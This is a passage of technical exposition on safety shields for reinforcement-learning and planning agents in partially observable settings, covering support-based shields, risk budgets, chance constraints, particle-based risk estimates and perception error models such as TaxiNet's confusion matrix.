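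A shield designed for a longer delay gives more protection against late messages, but it also blocks more actions and may leave no safe strategy, as in the 4 × 4 room.

Chen and colleagues leave random delays to future work, but they expect an advantage because most messages arrive well before the deadline. Knowing how likely each delay is can help only if the designer accepts some risk of a violation, because a shield that guarantees safety has to allow for every delay that has positive probability. If arbitrarily long delays are possible, however unlikely, the agent must be able to stay safe without ever receiving another report.

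## Overcautious shields and actions that gather information

A shield built for long delays keeps the agent away from dangers that usually aren't there, because the agent can't rule them out from an old report. Any shield based on supports can be overcautious in this way, and some block so much that the agent can't do its task. Sometimes the designer can fix this with a better model or a longer computation. In other cases the agent has to learn more about the true state before it acts, which is impossible with some sensors.

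### Where the overcaution comes from

A support contains no probabilities, so a state with a probability of one in a million restricts the agent as much as a state with a probability of one half. If the model is exact and the winning region is maximal, nothing else makes the shield overcautious, because every blocked action can lead to a support from which no policy satisfies the specification almost surely. Allowing such an action may be sensible, but the designer then has to give up the guarantee of zero risk.

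The other sources of overcaution lie in the model or the computation, and a designer can remove them without weakening the guarantee.

A partial model may contain transitions that never occur. Suppose a cautious designer lets the hazard in the fork example's model switch branches while the agent goes forward. Then even an exact look is useless, because "forward" leads from {C-left} to {F-left, F-right}. The shield blocks "forward" everywhere, although the real hazard never moves. The designer can delete the extra transition if there is a physical reason it can't happen. Data alone can't justify deleting it, because even if the hazard stays put in 10,000 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a move extends to about 3 in 10,000.

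The computed region may also be smaller than the maximal one. On a version of Evade with 4,232 states, the solver used by Junges and colleagues took 49 seconds to find a region that covered the start and contained about 50 million supports. The region had doubled in size by the time the solver finished, after 142 seconds. On the version with 8,108 states, the final region was about four times as large as the first one to cover the start. Junges and colleagues also let shielded agents move at random and report that larger regions gave the agents more freedom, though they show this in videos and don't measure it.

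Finally, a designer may merge states to keep the model small. If C-left and C-right became a single corridor state, "forward" would have to be able to lead from it to either F-left or F-right. Even an exact look couldn't help, because the model would have no separate states for the two corridors. Splitting the state again solves the problem but makes the model larger.

To find out why a shield blocks a particular action, a designer can take a next support outside the region and run the solver on it with more time or memory. If the solver finds a winning policy, the region was too small. If every policy from that support has a run in the model that ends in an unsafe state, the designer can check such runs for steps that never happen in reality or that exist only because the model merges states.

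### The fork with a noisy look

None of these repairs helps at the fork with the noisy look. The model is exact, no states are merged, and the example is small enough to compute the maximal region by hand. Only four supports can occur:

| Support | What can follow | Avoid-only specification | Reach-avoid specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C-left, C-right} | look: the same support; forward: {F-left, F-right} | stays, with "look" | removed |
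| {F-left, F-right} | either turn: {*crash*} or {*goal*} | removed | removed |
| {*crash*} | the run is over | removed | removed |
| {*goal*} | the run is over | stays | stays |

Looking never changes the support, so an avoid-only shield lets the agent do nothing but look, forever. The only safe action leads back to the starting support, so for the reach-avoid specification the calculation removes that support too, which leaves nothing for a shield to enforce.

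Repeated looks make one side more and more probable, but a shield based on supports can't use these probabilities. The supports {C-left} and {C-right} are still winning in this version of the example, but the agent can't reach them from where it starts.

### When looking helps

Looking shrinks the support only if the reading has probability exactly zero in at least one state the agent could be in, so improving the noisy look from 85% to 99.99% accuracy would not change which actions the shield allows.

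A less informative sensor can be more useful. Suppose the agent has two detectors, one for each branch. A detector beeps with probability 0.3 if the hazard is in its branch and never beeps otherwise. If the agent had to choose a branch after one look, it would be right 65% of the time with these detectors (30% from a beep, plus half of the remaining 70% by guessing), compared with 85% with the noisy look. But a beep rules out one of the two states, while silence leaves the support unchanged. The agent can therefore look until it hears a beep, which takes 3.3 looks on average, and then reach the goal without risk.

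One detector would not be enough, because if it covers only the left branch and the hazard is on the right, the agent waits forever for a beep that can't come. A calculation that treats supports as ordinary states would give the wrong answer here, as it does with the dummy door, because a beep always looks possible from {C-left, C-right}. Almost-sure reaching requires that the agent can eventually learn enough in *every* state it might be in.

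The zero probabilities in the sensor model have to be correct, like the rest of the model. If a detector gives a false alarm once in a million looks and the designer enters that probability as zero, the shield will allow actions that can lead to a crash.

Information can also go out of date. The hazard at the fork stays where it is, so the agent needs only one exact reading. In Evade, however, the set of cells where the pursuing robot could be grows again whenever the robot moves out of sight.

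### Which looks a shield allows

A shield built from the maximal winning region allows every winning policy. It therefore allows every information-gathering action after which the agent can still complete its task safely, because some winning policy takes that action.

If looking leaves the state unchanged, as it does at the fork, the shield allows it in every winning support, because the new support is a subset of the old one and therefore also winning. But looking often takes time or energy. In Evade, the agent normally sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. The pursuer may move during the scan, so the shield allows a scan only if the agent will still be in a winning support after standing still for a step.

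In one run shown by Carr and colleagues, the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent scanned instead, which narrowed down where the pursuer could be. The scan is useful because it can't give a false positive.

If a shield uses a region smaller than the maximal one, it can block actions that gather useful information. Suppose the corridor also has a long detour that avoids both branches, and the agent has to climb to a lookout point to see the hazard. The first policy the solver finds might take the detour. The supports along the detour form a correct region, and an agent that stays in it can always reach the goal. But the supports at the lookout point are not in the region, so the shield blocks the climb, and the learner can never discover that looking would let it take a much shorter route. If the designer lets the solver continue until it has added those supports, the shield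 will allow the climb.

### Making the agent look

A shield allows the agent to look but rarely forces it to. At the fork with the exact look, the agent must look first. In Evade, other moves are usually available, and the agent may never learn to scan.

Fairness helps only in the long run, because a fair policy may not scan until long after the episode has ended.

Rewards can discourage an agent from gathering information. In Evade, the agent receives a reward only at the door, and extra rewards for getting closer to the door don't encourage scanning, because a scan doesn't bring the agent any closer. When the agent loses a point at each step, as in Obstacle, it also loses a point for any step it spends looking. The learner has to discover from whole episodes that looking was worthwhile.

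A designer can instead reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty. One common bonus is

λ × (H(b) − H(b′))

where b is the belief before a step, b′ is the belief after it, and λ is a weight. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent knows the state. If rewards are not discounted, the bonuses in an episode add up to λ times the difference between the first and last entropy. The agent therefore can't collect unlimited bonuses by scanning over and over, because it loses points whenever the pursuer disappears and its uncertainty grows. If the designer paid for decreases without charging for increases, the agent could profit from repeatedly losing sight of the pursuer and finding it again.

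Entropy requires probabilities, which a partial model doesn't have. The logarithm of the number of states in the support can replace entropy, and it also matches the information the shield can use. At the fork with the noisy look, the entropy bonus rewards the agent on average for looking, even though looking will never unblock an action. A bonus based on the support is always zero there.

### Planning for future information

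A planner can also account for the value of information without a bonus. At the fork with the noisy look, and without a shield, an agent that turns immediately chooses correctly half the time. If a planner assumes that its belief will stay the same, it predicts the same accuracy after a look, so looking seems to waste a step. If it calculates how each possible reading would change its belief, it predicts 85% accuracy after one look. Control theorists call this dual control because an action both changes the state and affects the controller's information about it. The planner POMCP also accounts for how observations would change its belief, since its search tree has a separate branch for each observation.

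*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) combines dual control with a shield for a self-driving car. The car detects the positions of other road users but not their intentions, such as which lane a driver prefers or whether the driver is paying attention. It can learn about these by approaching another car and observing how the driver reacts. The planner samples possible intentions and builds a tree of possible futures. It updates its belief after each predicted reaction in the first few steps of the tree, then keeps the belief fixed in the later steps to save time.

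The shield has a set of safe states and a fallback policy that can keep the car in this set whatever the other drivers do. If the planned action could take the car out of the set, the fallback policy takes over. This override can cause a sudden manoeuvre that hurts the car's performance, so the planner predicts where the shield would intervene and tries to avoid those situations. The earlier planner in *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) also anticipated overrides, but it didn't probe other drivers and assumed that they ignored the car.

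Hu and colleagues prove that the car stays in the safe set if it starts there. They also prove that its actions can affect its uncertainty about other drivers, but not that it gathers the best possible amount of information.

The cost in these experiments combines deviation from the desired path with steering and acceleration effort. In 50 simulated overtaking trials, the full method had no collisions and an average cost of 1.30. The planner without a shield, tuned until it also had no collisions, had an average cost of 1.61. At an intersection with a pedestrian, the costs were 1.25 for the full method and 1.67 for the safest version without a shield. These comparisons change two things at once, because the full method both adds a shield and anticipates it when planning.

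A third test is more informative because every planner had a shield. It used 50 recorded trajectories of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Planner | Gathers information actively | Anticipates the shield | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | 1.09 |
| Dual control only | yes | no | 1.35 |
| Entropy bonus | yes | no | 1.57 |
| Belief fixed while planning | no | no | 1.81 |
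| Game-theoretic planner | no | no | 1.86 |
| Acts on the most likely intention | no | no | 1.89 |

When the planner anticipated the shield, its cost fell by 19% (p = 0.024). Dual control's advantage over the planner with a fixed belief is better supported (p = 0.003), but its advantage over the entropy bonus could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Hu and colleagues expected weaker effects in this test because a recorded driver can't react to probing.

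They also ran four trials with one-tenth-scale cars, in which the other car would yield if the robot came close enough. A planner that anticipated the shield but didn't seek information was too cautious to overtake, while the full method succeeded. Each planner had only one trial, so the results demonstrate the method but don't measure how reliably it works.

In these tests, learning about the other driver never changed which actions the shield allowed, because the shield always guarded against everything the driver could do. The information only helped the planner choose better among the allowed actions. With a shield based on supports, gathering information can also unblock actions, so planning to gather it may be worth more there, though these tests don't measure that.

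### Choosing better sensors

If no sequence of looks can shrink the support enough, the designer can change the sensors. At the fork with the noisy look, a sign that gives F-left and F-right different observations would be enough. "Forward" would then lead to the support {F-left} or {F-right}, so the agent would know which way to turn without looking first or remembering anything.

*Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) automates this choice. The designer specifies the states and transitions but leaves some or all observations open. A SAT solver looks for at most ν additional observations and a policy with at most μ memory values that reaches the goal almost surely. The formula adds variables for the observation each state produces to the earlier formula for small policies. The designer can also require two states to share an observation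 if no real sensor could tell them apart. For fixed limits on observations and memory, the problem is NP-complete.

Memory can sometimes replace sensors. In one example, an agent has to walk two cells to the right and then pick up a treasure, and any mistake is fatal. An agent with three memory values can count its steps, so it can succeed even if every cell gives the same observation. With only two values, it needs the last cell to give a different observation.

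On standard test problems, the solver needed far fewer observations than the original models contained:

| Problem | Observations in the original model | Observations that were enough | Memory values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape, 2 × 2 grid | 179 | 5 | 5 |
| Escape, 2 × 2 grid | 179 | 3 | 12 |
| Hallway, 226 states | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The largest model had 10,003 states and took about 25 minutes. These results guarantee only that *one* policy wins from the start, but a learner needs a choice of actions, and the smallest set of observations may leave it very few. More detailed observations never make a winning support losing, because the agent can ignore the extra detail, and they often let the shield allow more actions. The solver's answer is therefore a minimum for a designer who plans to train a learner.

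### Is zero risk worth the cost?

One argument for zero-risk shields is that the designer only needs to know which transitions and observations are possible. A shield that tolerates a small risk also needs their probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for rare events. Zero risk per step also remains zero over any number of steps. If a shield tolerates some risk, maximising reward encourages the learner to take that risk whenever doing so increases reward. Hu and colleagues chose a shield that considers the worst case because planners that only limit the probability of a collision can fail when another driver does something unlikely.

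Zero risk can also be cheap, as it was on Evade, where the shield hardly affected the returns.

The opposing argument is that real sensors rarely give readings that are strictly impossible in some states. If every reading is possible in every state, however improbable, no observation ever removes a state from the support, and the agent is in the same position as at the noisy fork. Refusing to act can also be dangerous, as when a car stops on a motorway. To avoid this, designers often treat very unlikely events as impossible. Hu and colleagues first describe disturbances such as wind with a normal distribution, which sets no limit on their size, but for the safety guarantee they assume that disturbances stay within fixed bounds. The guarantee is useful, but it doesn't account for the risk that a disturbance exceeds those bounds.

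This objection is decisive only when the agent needs information that its sensors can never provide with certainty. A designer can check for this before training by testing whether the starting support is winning for the reach-avoid specification. If a complete method shows that it isn't, and the model has no spurious transitions or merged states, more training or a better reward won't help. Phasing out the shield after training would remove the guarantee without limiting the risk. The designer has to add a sensor, change the task or decide explicitly how much risk to accept.

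## Shields that accept a bounded risk

At the fork with the noisy look, a shield that allows no risk keeps the agent in the corridor forever. To let the agent go forward, a designer has to choose a risk threshold and decide which probability it limits. The second choice matters because a shield that limits the risk of each step to 1% can still allow a crash in most runs.

### Three measures of risk

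The simplest measure is the belief mass on unsafe states, which is the sum of b(s) over all states s in AVOID. To judge an action a in advance, a shield can calculate how much mass the action would move into AVOID:

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) × P(s′ | s, a), summed over all states s and all s′ in AVOID

A one-step shield allows a if r(b, a) is at most the threshold δ.

The second measure is the probability that the agent enters AVOID at any time during the rest of the run if it follows a particular policy. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, call this the execution risk. If the policy's next action is a, the execution risk R satisfies

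R(b) = r(b, a) + (1 − r(b, a)) × Σ Pr(z) R(b′)

The sum runs over the observations z, and b′ is the belief after observing z. Both Pr(z) and b′ are conditional on the action not causing a violation. If R is zero when no steps are left, applying the formula repeatedly gives the risk within one step, within two steps and so on. These values rise towards the risk of the whole run. A shield can use this measure to calculate the risk of taking a and then following a fixed fallback policy.

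The third measure is the minimal risk M(b), the smallest execution risk that any policy can achieve. M(b, a) is the minimal risk if the agent first takes a:

M(b, a) = r(b, a) + (1 − r(b, a)) × Σ Pr(z) M(b′)

M(b) is the smallest of these values over all actions. Whether it is below a given threshold is undecidable in general, so a shield usually has to use an approximation.

| Shield | Allows action a if | What this promises |
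|---|---|---|
| One-step | r(b, a) ≤ δ | The next step causes a violation with probability at most δ |
| Fallback | a, followed by the fallback policy, has risk at most δ | If the fallback takes over now, the risk for the rest of the run is at most δ |
| Minimal-risk | M(b, a) ≤ δ | The agent could still keep the risk for the rest of the run to about δ |

Suppose the agent is in the corridor, has not looked yet, and has a shield with a threshold of 1%. The one-step shield allows "forward" because no crash can happen on that step. At the fork, each turn has a risk of 0.5, so the shield blocks both and the agent is stuck, just as it was with the perfect-perception shield. The other two shields block "forward" because they also account for the risk of the later turn.

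### The noisy fork, with a threshold

Each reading of "left" multiplies the odds that the hazard is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each reading of "right" divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on the lead k, the number of readings for one side minus the number for the other. If the agent turns away from the side with more readings, it crashes with probability 1 / (1 + (17/3)ᵏ).

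| Lead | Risk of turning | Average number of looks to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.00097 | 5.7 |

A minimal-risk shield with a threshold of 20% allows "forward" after one look. Thresholds of 10% and 5% both require a lead of two, 1% requires three, and 0.1% requires four. The shield always allows "look", because an agent that keeps looking never crashes. At the fork, it allows only the turn away from the more likely hazard.

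If the agent goes forward as soon as the shield allows it, the risk in the table is also the risk of the whole run, because the agent takes only one chance. Each extra reading of lead takes only about one and a half more looks and reduces the probability of a crash by a factor of more than five.

### How a small allowance adds up

Most tasks involve more than one risky decision. Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries and can make each one by a safe road or by a faster shortcut with a 1% risk of a crash. The minimal risk of taking a shortcut is 1%, because the robot could use the safe road for every later delivery. A shield with a fresh 1% allowance at every step therefore permits every shortcut. A robot that always takes the shortcut survives all 100 deliveries with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it crashes in about 63% of runs.

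The shield's guarantee is correct each time because the robot could stop taking risks, but the learner gets more reward by continuing to take them. Heck, Macák and colleagues identified the same problem for agents that observe the state.

A budget carried along the history prevents this. The budget d starts at δ, and after each action the shield subtracts that action's one-step risk. It allows an action only if the remainder will be enough to continue, whatever the agent observes next:

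r(b, a) + M(b′) ≤ d, for every belief b′ that can follow

With a budget of 1%, the delivery robot can take one shortcut, and with 5% it can take five. The total risk stays within the budget δ whatever the learner does, because the probability that the first violation happens at a given step is at most the average one-step risk at that step, and the one-step risks along every history add up to at most δ.

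The difference also matters at the fork if the run consists of 100 rounds, each with a new hazard. An agent with a fresh 1% allowance in each round can go forward with a lead of three every time, which gives it a 42% chance of crashing at some point in the run. Waiting for a lead of six in every round reduces the total risk to 0.3% but raises the average number of looks per round from 4.2 to 8.6. Under a budget, the agent can also spread its risk unevenly. It can use over half of a 1% budget in the first round and still continue, but it then has to wait for longer and longer leads.

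### Averages and unlucky histories

The budget rule above must hold after every observation. Chance-constrained planning, an older approach, limits only the violation probability calculated at the start of the run, so low risk after one observation can offset high risk after another.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong, with an example that limits expected cost instead of probability. A rover must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel B is known to be clear. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks costs 10 in wheel damage. The expected cost must not exceed 5. A sensor reports whether A is rocky and is right 80% of the time.

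The expected cost of entering A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 otherwise. The average is 5, so the rover may plan to enter A whatever the sensor reports. In half of all runs, it then enters a tunnel it believes is rocky, although a safe one is available. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. It is a correct solution to the problem as stated, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Replanning after the report would make the rover choose B, but the original plan would then no longer earn the reward that justified it.

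Their remedy is to apply the limit after every history. The remaining budget follows the rule

new budget = (old budget − expected cost of the action) / γ

where γ is the discount factor. In the cave, the budget is still 5 when the report arrives, so the rover may enter A only if the sensor reports no rocks. Its expected cost at the start falls from 5 to 1, which means that most of the permitted cost goes unused.

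With γ = 1 and a violation counted as 1, this is the budget rule for the delivery robot. With γ below 1, it no longer limits the probability of a violation, because later violations count less. For γ = 0.95, a crash after 100 steps counts only 0.6% as much as a crash now.

An agent can also be able to keep its average risk below a limit but unable to keep its risk below that limit after every history. Suppose the agent has to turn after one look at the two detectors from the previous section, which beep with probability 0.3 when the hazard is in their branch and never otherwise. A beep removes all risk, but after silence the agent has to guess. The risk is 35% on average and 50% after silence, so the agent can meet a 40% limit on the risk computed at the start of the run, but not one that applies after every observation.

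Zhitnikov and Indelman take an approach between these two in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022). They constrain future beliefs and add a confidence parameter for how reliably the constraint has to hold. Their *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) builds this kind of constraint into a tree search that can return an answer at any time.

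Santana and colleagues' planner handles the chance constraint directly. It searches forward through possible actions and observations for the best deterministic policy over a fixed number of steps. To save time, it computes a lower bound on the execution risk and can discard a whole branch if that bound is already too high. They demonstrated the planner on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. The resulting policy could serve as a shield's fallback.

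*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) notes that randomised policies can do better than deterministic ones under a chance constraint. At the noisy fork with a 2% limit, waiting for a lead of two is too risky at 3%, while waiting for a lead of three carries only about a quarter of the allowed risk. An agent that randomly picks the shorter wait 58% of the time stays within 2% overall and needs 3.3 looks on average, compared with 4.2 if it always waits for three. But whenever it picks the shorter wait, it knowingly accepts the 3% risk. Ho and colleagues regard this as another form of self-destruction, and they prove that under their rule some deterministic policy is always optimal, provided at least one policy satisfies the rule.

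### Which way an approximation errs

There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program can't store the minimal risk of each one. Calculating M at a finite grid of beliefs and interpolating between them is unsafe for a shield, because interpolation can underestimate the risk.

The execution risk of a fixed policy is linear in the belief, because it is the average of the policy's risks from each state, weighted by the probability of that state. M is the minimum of many such functions, so it is concave. A concave function lies on or above the straight line between any two points on its graph, so interpolation never overestimates M and often underestimates it.

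At the fork, let p be the probability that the hazard is on the left. The minimal risk is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the agent knows which way to turn. Interpolating between only these two grid points gives zero risk for every p, even p = 0.5, where the true risk is 0.5. A shield that relied on this grid would let the agent go forward without looking. Interpolation underestimates the risk because it treats an uncertain belief as a random choice between grid points and assumes the agent will learn which one was chosen.

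A finer grid reduces the error without changing its direction. With grid points at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the estimate at p = 0.5 is 1/3, which is still too low.

A sound shield needs an upper bound on the minimal risk, and any policy whose risk is known provides one. For the finite-state controllers described earlier, a program can calculate the risk R(s, n) from each state s and memory node n by solving a system of linear equations. The bound is then

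U(b) = the smallest value, over all nodes n, of Σ b(s) R(s, n)

At the fork, the policy "turn left" has risk p and "turn right" has risk 1 − p, and the smaller of the two is exactly M. With too few policies, the bound is too high and the shield blocks more actions than it needs to, but it never admits an action whose minimal risk exceeds the threshold.

Alexander Bork and co-authors calculate both kinds of bound with the verification program Storm. They explore the reachable beliefs up to some point, then assign values to the beliefs beyond it. When the quantity is minimal risk, they get the lower bound by replacing each such belief with a mixture of nearby grid points, and the upper bound by stopping there and using the value of a known policy. Santana and colleagues use their lower bound to prove that an action is too risky, but justifying an action as safe enough to allow requires an upper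 bound.

In a model with continuous states, a belief may be too complicated to store exactly, so designers often describe it by a mean and a variance. They can then look for a barrier function W, which assigns a number W(b) to every belief b. W(b) must be at least the probability that b assigns to AVOID, and no action the shield allows may raise W on average. If a run that enters AVOID stays there, the probability of a violation by any given time equals the average probability that the beliefs at that time assign to AVOID. This is at most the average of W, which never rises, so the risk of the whole run is at most the starting value of W. The difficulty is finding a W whose starting value is small enough to be useful.

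Designers who want to limit how bad the worst outcomes are, not just how often they occur, can use conditional value at risk or another coherent risk measure. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) looks for finite-state controllers that do well on such measures. The more recent *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* uses a simplified model to calculate upper and lower bounds on conditional value at risk, then discards actions that the bounds show to be suboptimal. These bounds come from samples, so they hold only with high probability.

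### Estimating risk from particles

In a planner such as POMCP, the obvious estimate of an action's risk is the fraction of particles for which the action leads to an unsafe outcome. This estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose the agent at the noisy fork has a lead of three and the threshold is 0.5%. The true risk is 0.55%, so the shield should keep "forward" blocked. With 1,000 independent particles, the estimate is at or below 0.5% about 53% of the time, and the shield then allows "forward". With 100,000 particles, this still happens about 2% of the time. To be safe, the shield should compare the threshold with an upper confidence limit on the risk instead of the estimate. Even if none of the particles goes wrong, it takes about 3,000 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. This confidence applies to a single check, so the chance of at least one wrong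 conclusion also grows over a long run.

In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (2023), Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli measured how POMCP's decisions depend on the number of particles. In their version of the rock-collecting task, a robot loses 100 points for picking up a worthless rock. With 32,768 or more particles, the planner picked up a rock only when its belief assigned at least about an 80% probability to the rock being valuable. It picked up rocks below that threshold 15 times with 16,384 particles and 237 times with 2,048. Sampling error may not be the only cause, because POMCP also ran fewer simulations when it had fewer particles.

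### Rules with a risk limit

Mazzi and colleagues prevent such decisions using a one-step shield that combines an expert's knowledge with the planner's own behaviour. The expert writes a rule with unknown values, such as "open the right-hand door only if the probability that the treasure is there is at least x", and adds a hard limit, such as x > 0.9. A solver then picks the x that makes the rule agree with as many of the planner's recorded decisions as possible without breaking the hard limit, so a few bad decisions in the recordings don't spoil the rule.

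This example comes from the tiger problem, which has the same sensor as the noisy fork. Given recordings of a badly tuned planner, the solver returned x = 0.966, just below the agent's belief of 0.970 after a lead of two.

At run time, before POMCP starts its search, the shield removes actions that break a rule. If no action remains, the agent takes a default safe action, which in the tiger problem is to listen. A design like this works only where a safe default exists, and the fork has none because the agent must turn there.

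A one-step shield can't foresee an empty battery, so in another task the expert builds the future into the rule. A robot uses one unit of charge in 80% of the segments it crosses and fails if it runs out between charging stations. If the next station is three segments away, its chance of getting there is

0.04 × b(1) + 0.36 × b(2) + b(3 or more)

where b(i) is the probability that the battery holds i units. With two units, for example, the robot fails only if it uses both in the first two segments, which has probability 0.64. This is the execution risk of driving to the next station, calculated by hand. The solver set the required chance of success at about 99%. The allowance is fresh at each station, so over a path of 35 segments with stations three to six segments apart, the rule could permit a total risk of roughly 6% to 11%.

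To test the shield, Mazzi and colleagues gave the planner bad settings, mostly for the constant c, which controls how much POMCP explores. The table shows average returns.

| Task | Setting | Without shield | With shield | Decisions changed by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | correct | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger | c far too low | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
| Choosing a robot's speed | correct | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
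| Choosing a robot's speed | c too low | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Battery | correct | 46.8 | 48.8 | 6 |
| Battery | c far too low | 30.3 | 42.5 | 155 |
| Rock collecting | 4,096 particles | 10.2 | 12.0 | 135 |

The shield produced large gains only when the planner had deliberately been given incorrect settings. With correct settings, it raised the return by at most about 5%. It took almost no extra time in most tasks.

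In the speed task, the learned rule as printed does not always keep the collision risk below the intended 5%. Driving fast causes a collision with probability 0.028 if the robot's path is clear, 0.11 if it is lightly obstructed and 0.25 if it is heavily obstructed. The rule lets the robot drive fast if the probability of a clear path is at least 0.910 *or* the probability of heavy obstruction is at most 0.011. A robot that is almost certain its path is lightly obstructed meets the second condition, although its collision risk is about 11%. Requiring both conditions would keep the risk below 5%.

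The shield also allows small deviations from a rule, measured by a distance between beliefs. One recorded belief breaks the speed rule but is close enough for the shield to allow driving fast. The risk for that belief is 5.05%, slightly above the limit. A designer who needs a firm limit should calculate the risk of each belief directly and allow no tolerance.

### Moving among pedestrians

All of these methods assume that the model's probabilities are correct, which is hard to justify when the model describes how people walk through a crowd. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoid modelling pedestrians with a POMDP. They extend the shields from *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, which handled only fixed obstacles. Their robot sees where the pedestrians are but knows its own position only to within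 a block of four cells.

A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position up to three steps ahead. The program compares its earlier predictions with where people went and picks a radius large enough to cover about 95% of recent errors. If too many new errors exceed the radius, the program gradually raises its coverage target. This method, adaptive conformal prediction, does not require assumptions about how people move. In one example, the radius is 0.736 cells for predictions one step ahead and 1.329 cells for two steps.

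The shield treats every cell too close to one of these circles as unsafe at that step. It then works backwards over belief supports for three steps, as in the game with nothing hidden. It therefore accepts no risk from the robot's uncertainty about its own position, but a 5% risk from prediction errors.

This 5% is an average over time. Assuming a good particle approximation of the belief, the theorem guarantees that the robot keeps its distance in at least 95% of time steps in the long run, but not that 95% of runs are free of violations. The shield also checks only three steps ahead, with new predictions at each step, so an action that is safe for three steps may lead to a position with no safe action left.

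The experiments used recorded pedestrians from three places and a required distance of half a cell. The results are averages over 100 runs.

| Recording | Pedestrians | Safe steps, no shield | Safe steps, shield without error circles | Safe steps, full shield | Closest distance, full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 45 | 89.3% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 0.51 cells |
| Hotel | 35 | 94.4% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 0.80 cells |
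| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 0.25 cells |

The full shield met the 95% target in all three rows, while the shield without error circles missed it in two. In the GC recording, however, the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.25 cells (standard deviation 0.15). A typical run therefore broke the half-cell rule at least once, even though the robot kept its distance in 95% of steps. The shield also nearly doubled the robot's travel time in that recording, from 40 to 74 seconds, but hardly changed it in the other two.

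## Shields for agents that see through a neural network

Every risk calculation in the previous section uses O(z | s′, a), the probability of each observation in each state. Nobody can write down these probabilities for a camera, because almost every image is unique. But an agent with a camera usually passes its images through a neural network, which returns one of a few labels, such as "left of the centreline, heading straight". A designer can treat the labels as the observations and measure how often the network returns each label in each state.

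### From images to a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. From a picture of the taxiway, TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading. The model divides distance into five ranges and heading into three, which gives 15 states plus failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true value and a column for each estimate. This is the matrix for heading:

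| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| left | 2,101 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| right | 1,972 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages in each row are estimates of the observation probabilities for that heading. The table stays small even when the network is large, and a designer needs only the network's outputs to build it.

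One assumption behind this abstraction is that the agent will meet the same conditions as in the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes.

The second is that errors at different steps are independent once the states are known, because an observation in a POMDP depends only on the current state and the last action. Camera images often violate this, since a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. For a plane heading right, the model puts the probability of two "left" readings in a row at about 1.1%, but if the same shadow causes both, it could be as high as 10.7%. If every reading at the noisy fork repeated the first, ten readings of "left" would still leave a 15% chance that the hazard is on the right, compared with about 3 in 100 million if the errors were independent.

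Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong, based on the activity of its neurons. After a rejection, the plane takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and on these the network got the heading right 76% of the time, compared with 70% without the guard. With a limit of ten pictures, the chance of aborting in the model is about 1 in 30 million per reading. This figure also assumes that rejections are independent, although consecutive pictures show nearly the same stretch of taxiway.

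### Intervals instead of estimates

The percentages in a confusion matrix contain sampling error, which can be large for states with few images. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use an interval POMDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each observation probability. They assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

The bounds are Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. If the network returned a label for k of the n images from a state, the interval with error level α is

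lower bound = the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper bound = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

where Beta is a standard family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. If the true probability were equal to the lower bound, a count of k or more would have a probability of only α/2, and the upper bound works the same way for a count of k or less. The interval contains the true probability at least 1 − α of the time, however small the sample. For planes heading right, TaxiNet's 1,017 correct readings out of 1,972 give a 95% interval of about 49% to 54%. Ten correct readings out of 20 would give 27% to 73%.

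When k is zero, the interval runs from zero to a positive upper bound. TaxiNet never read "right" for a plane heading left, but the 95% interval for that error still extends to about 0.18%. A shield based on supports depends on which readings are impossible, and no amount of data can establish that.

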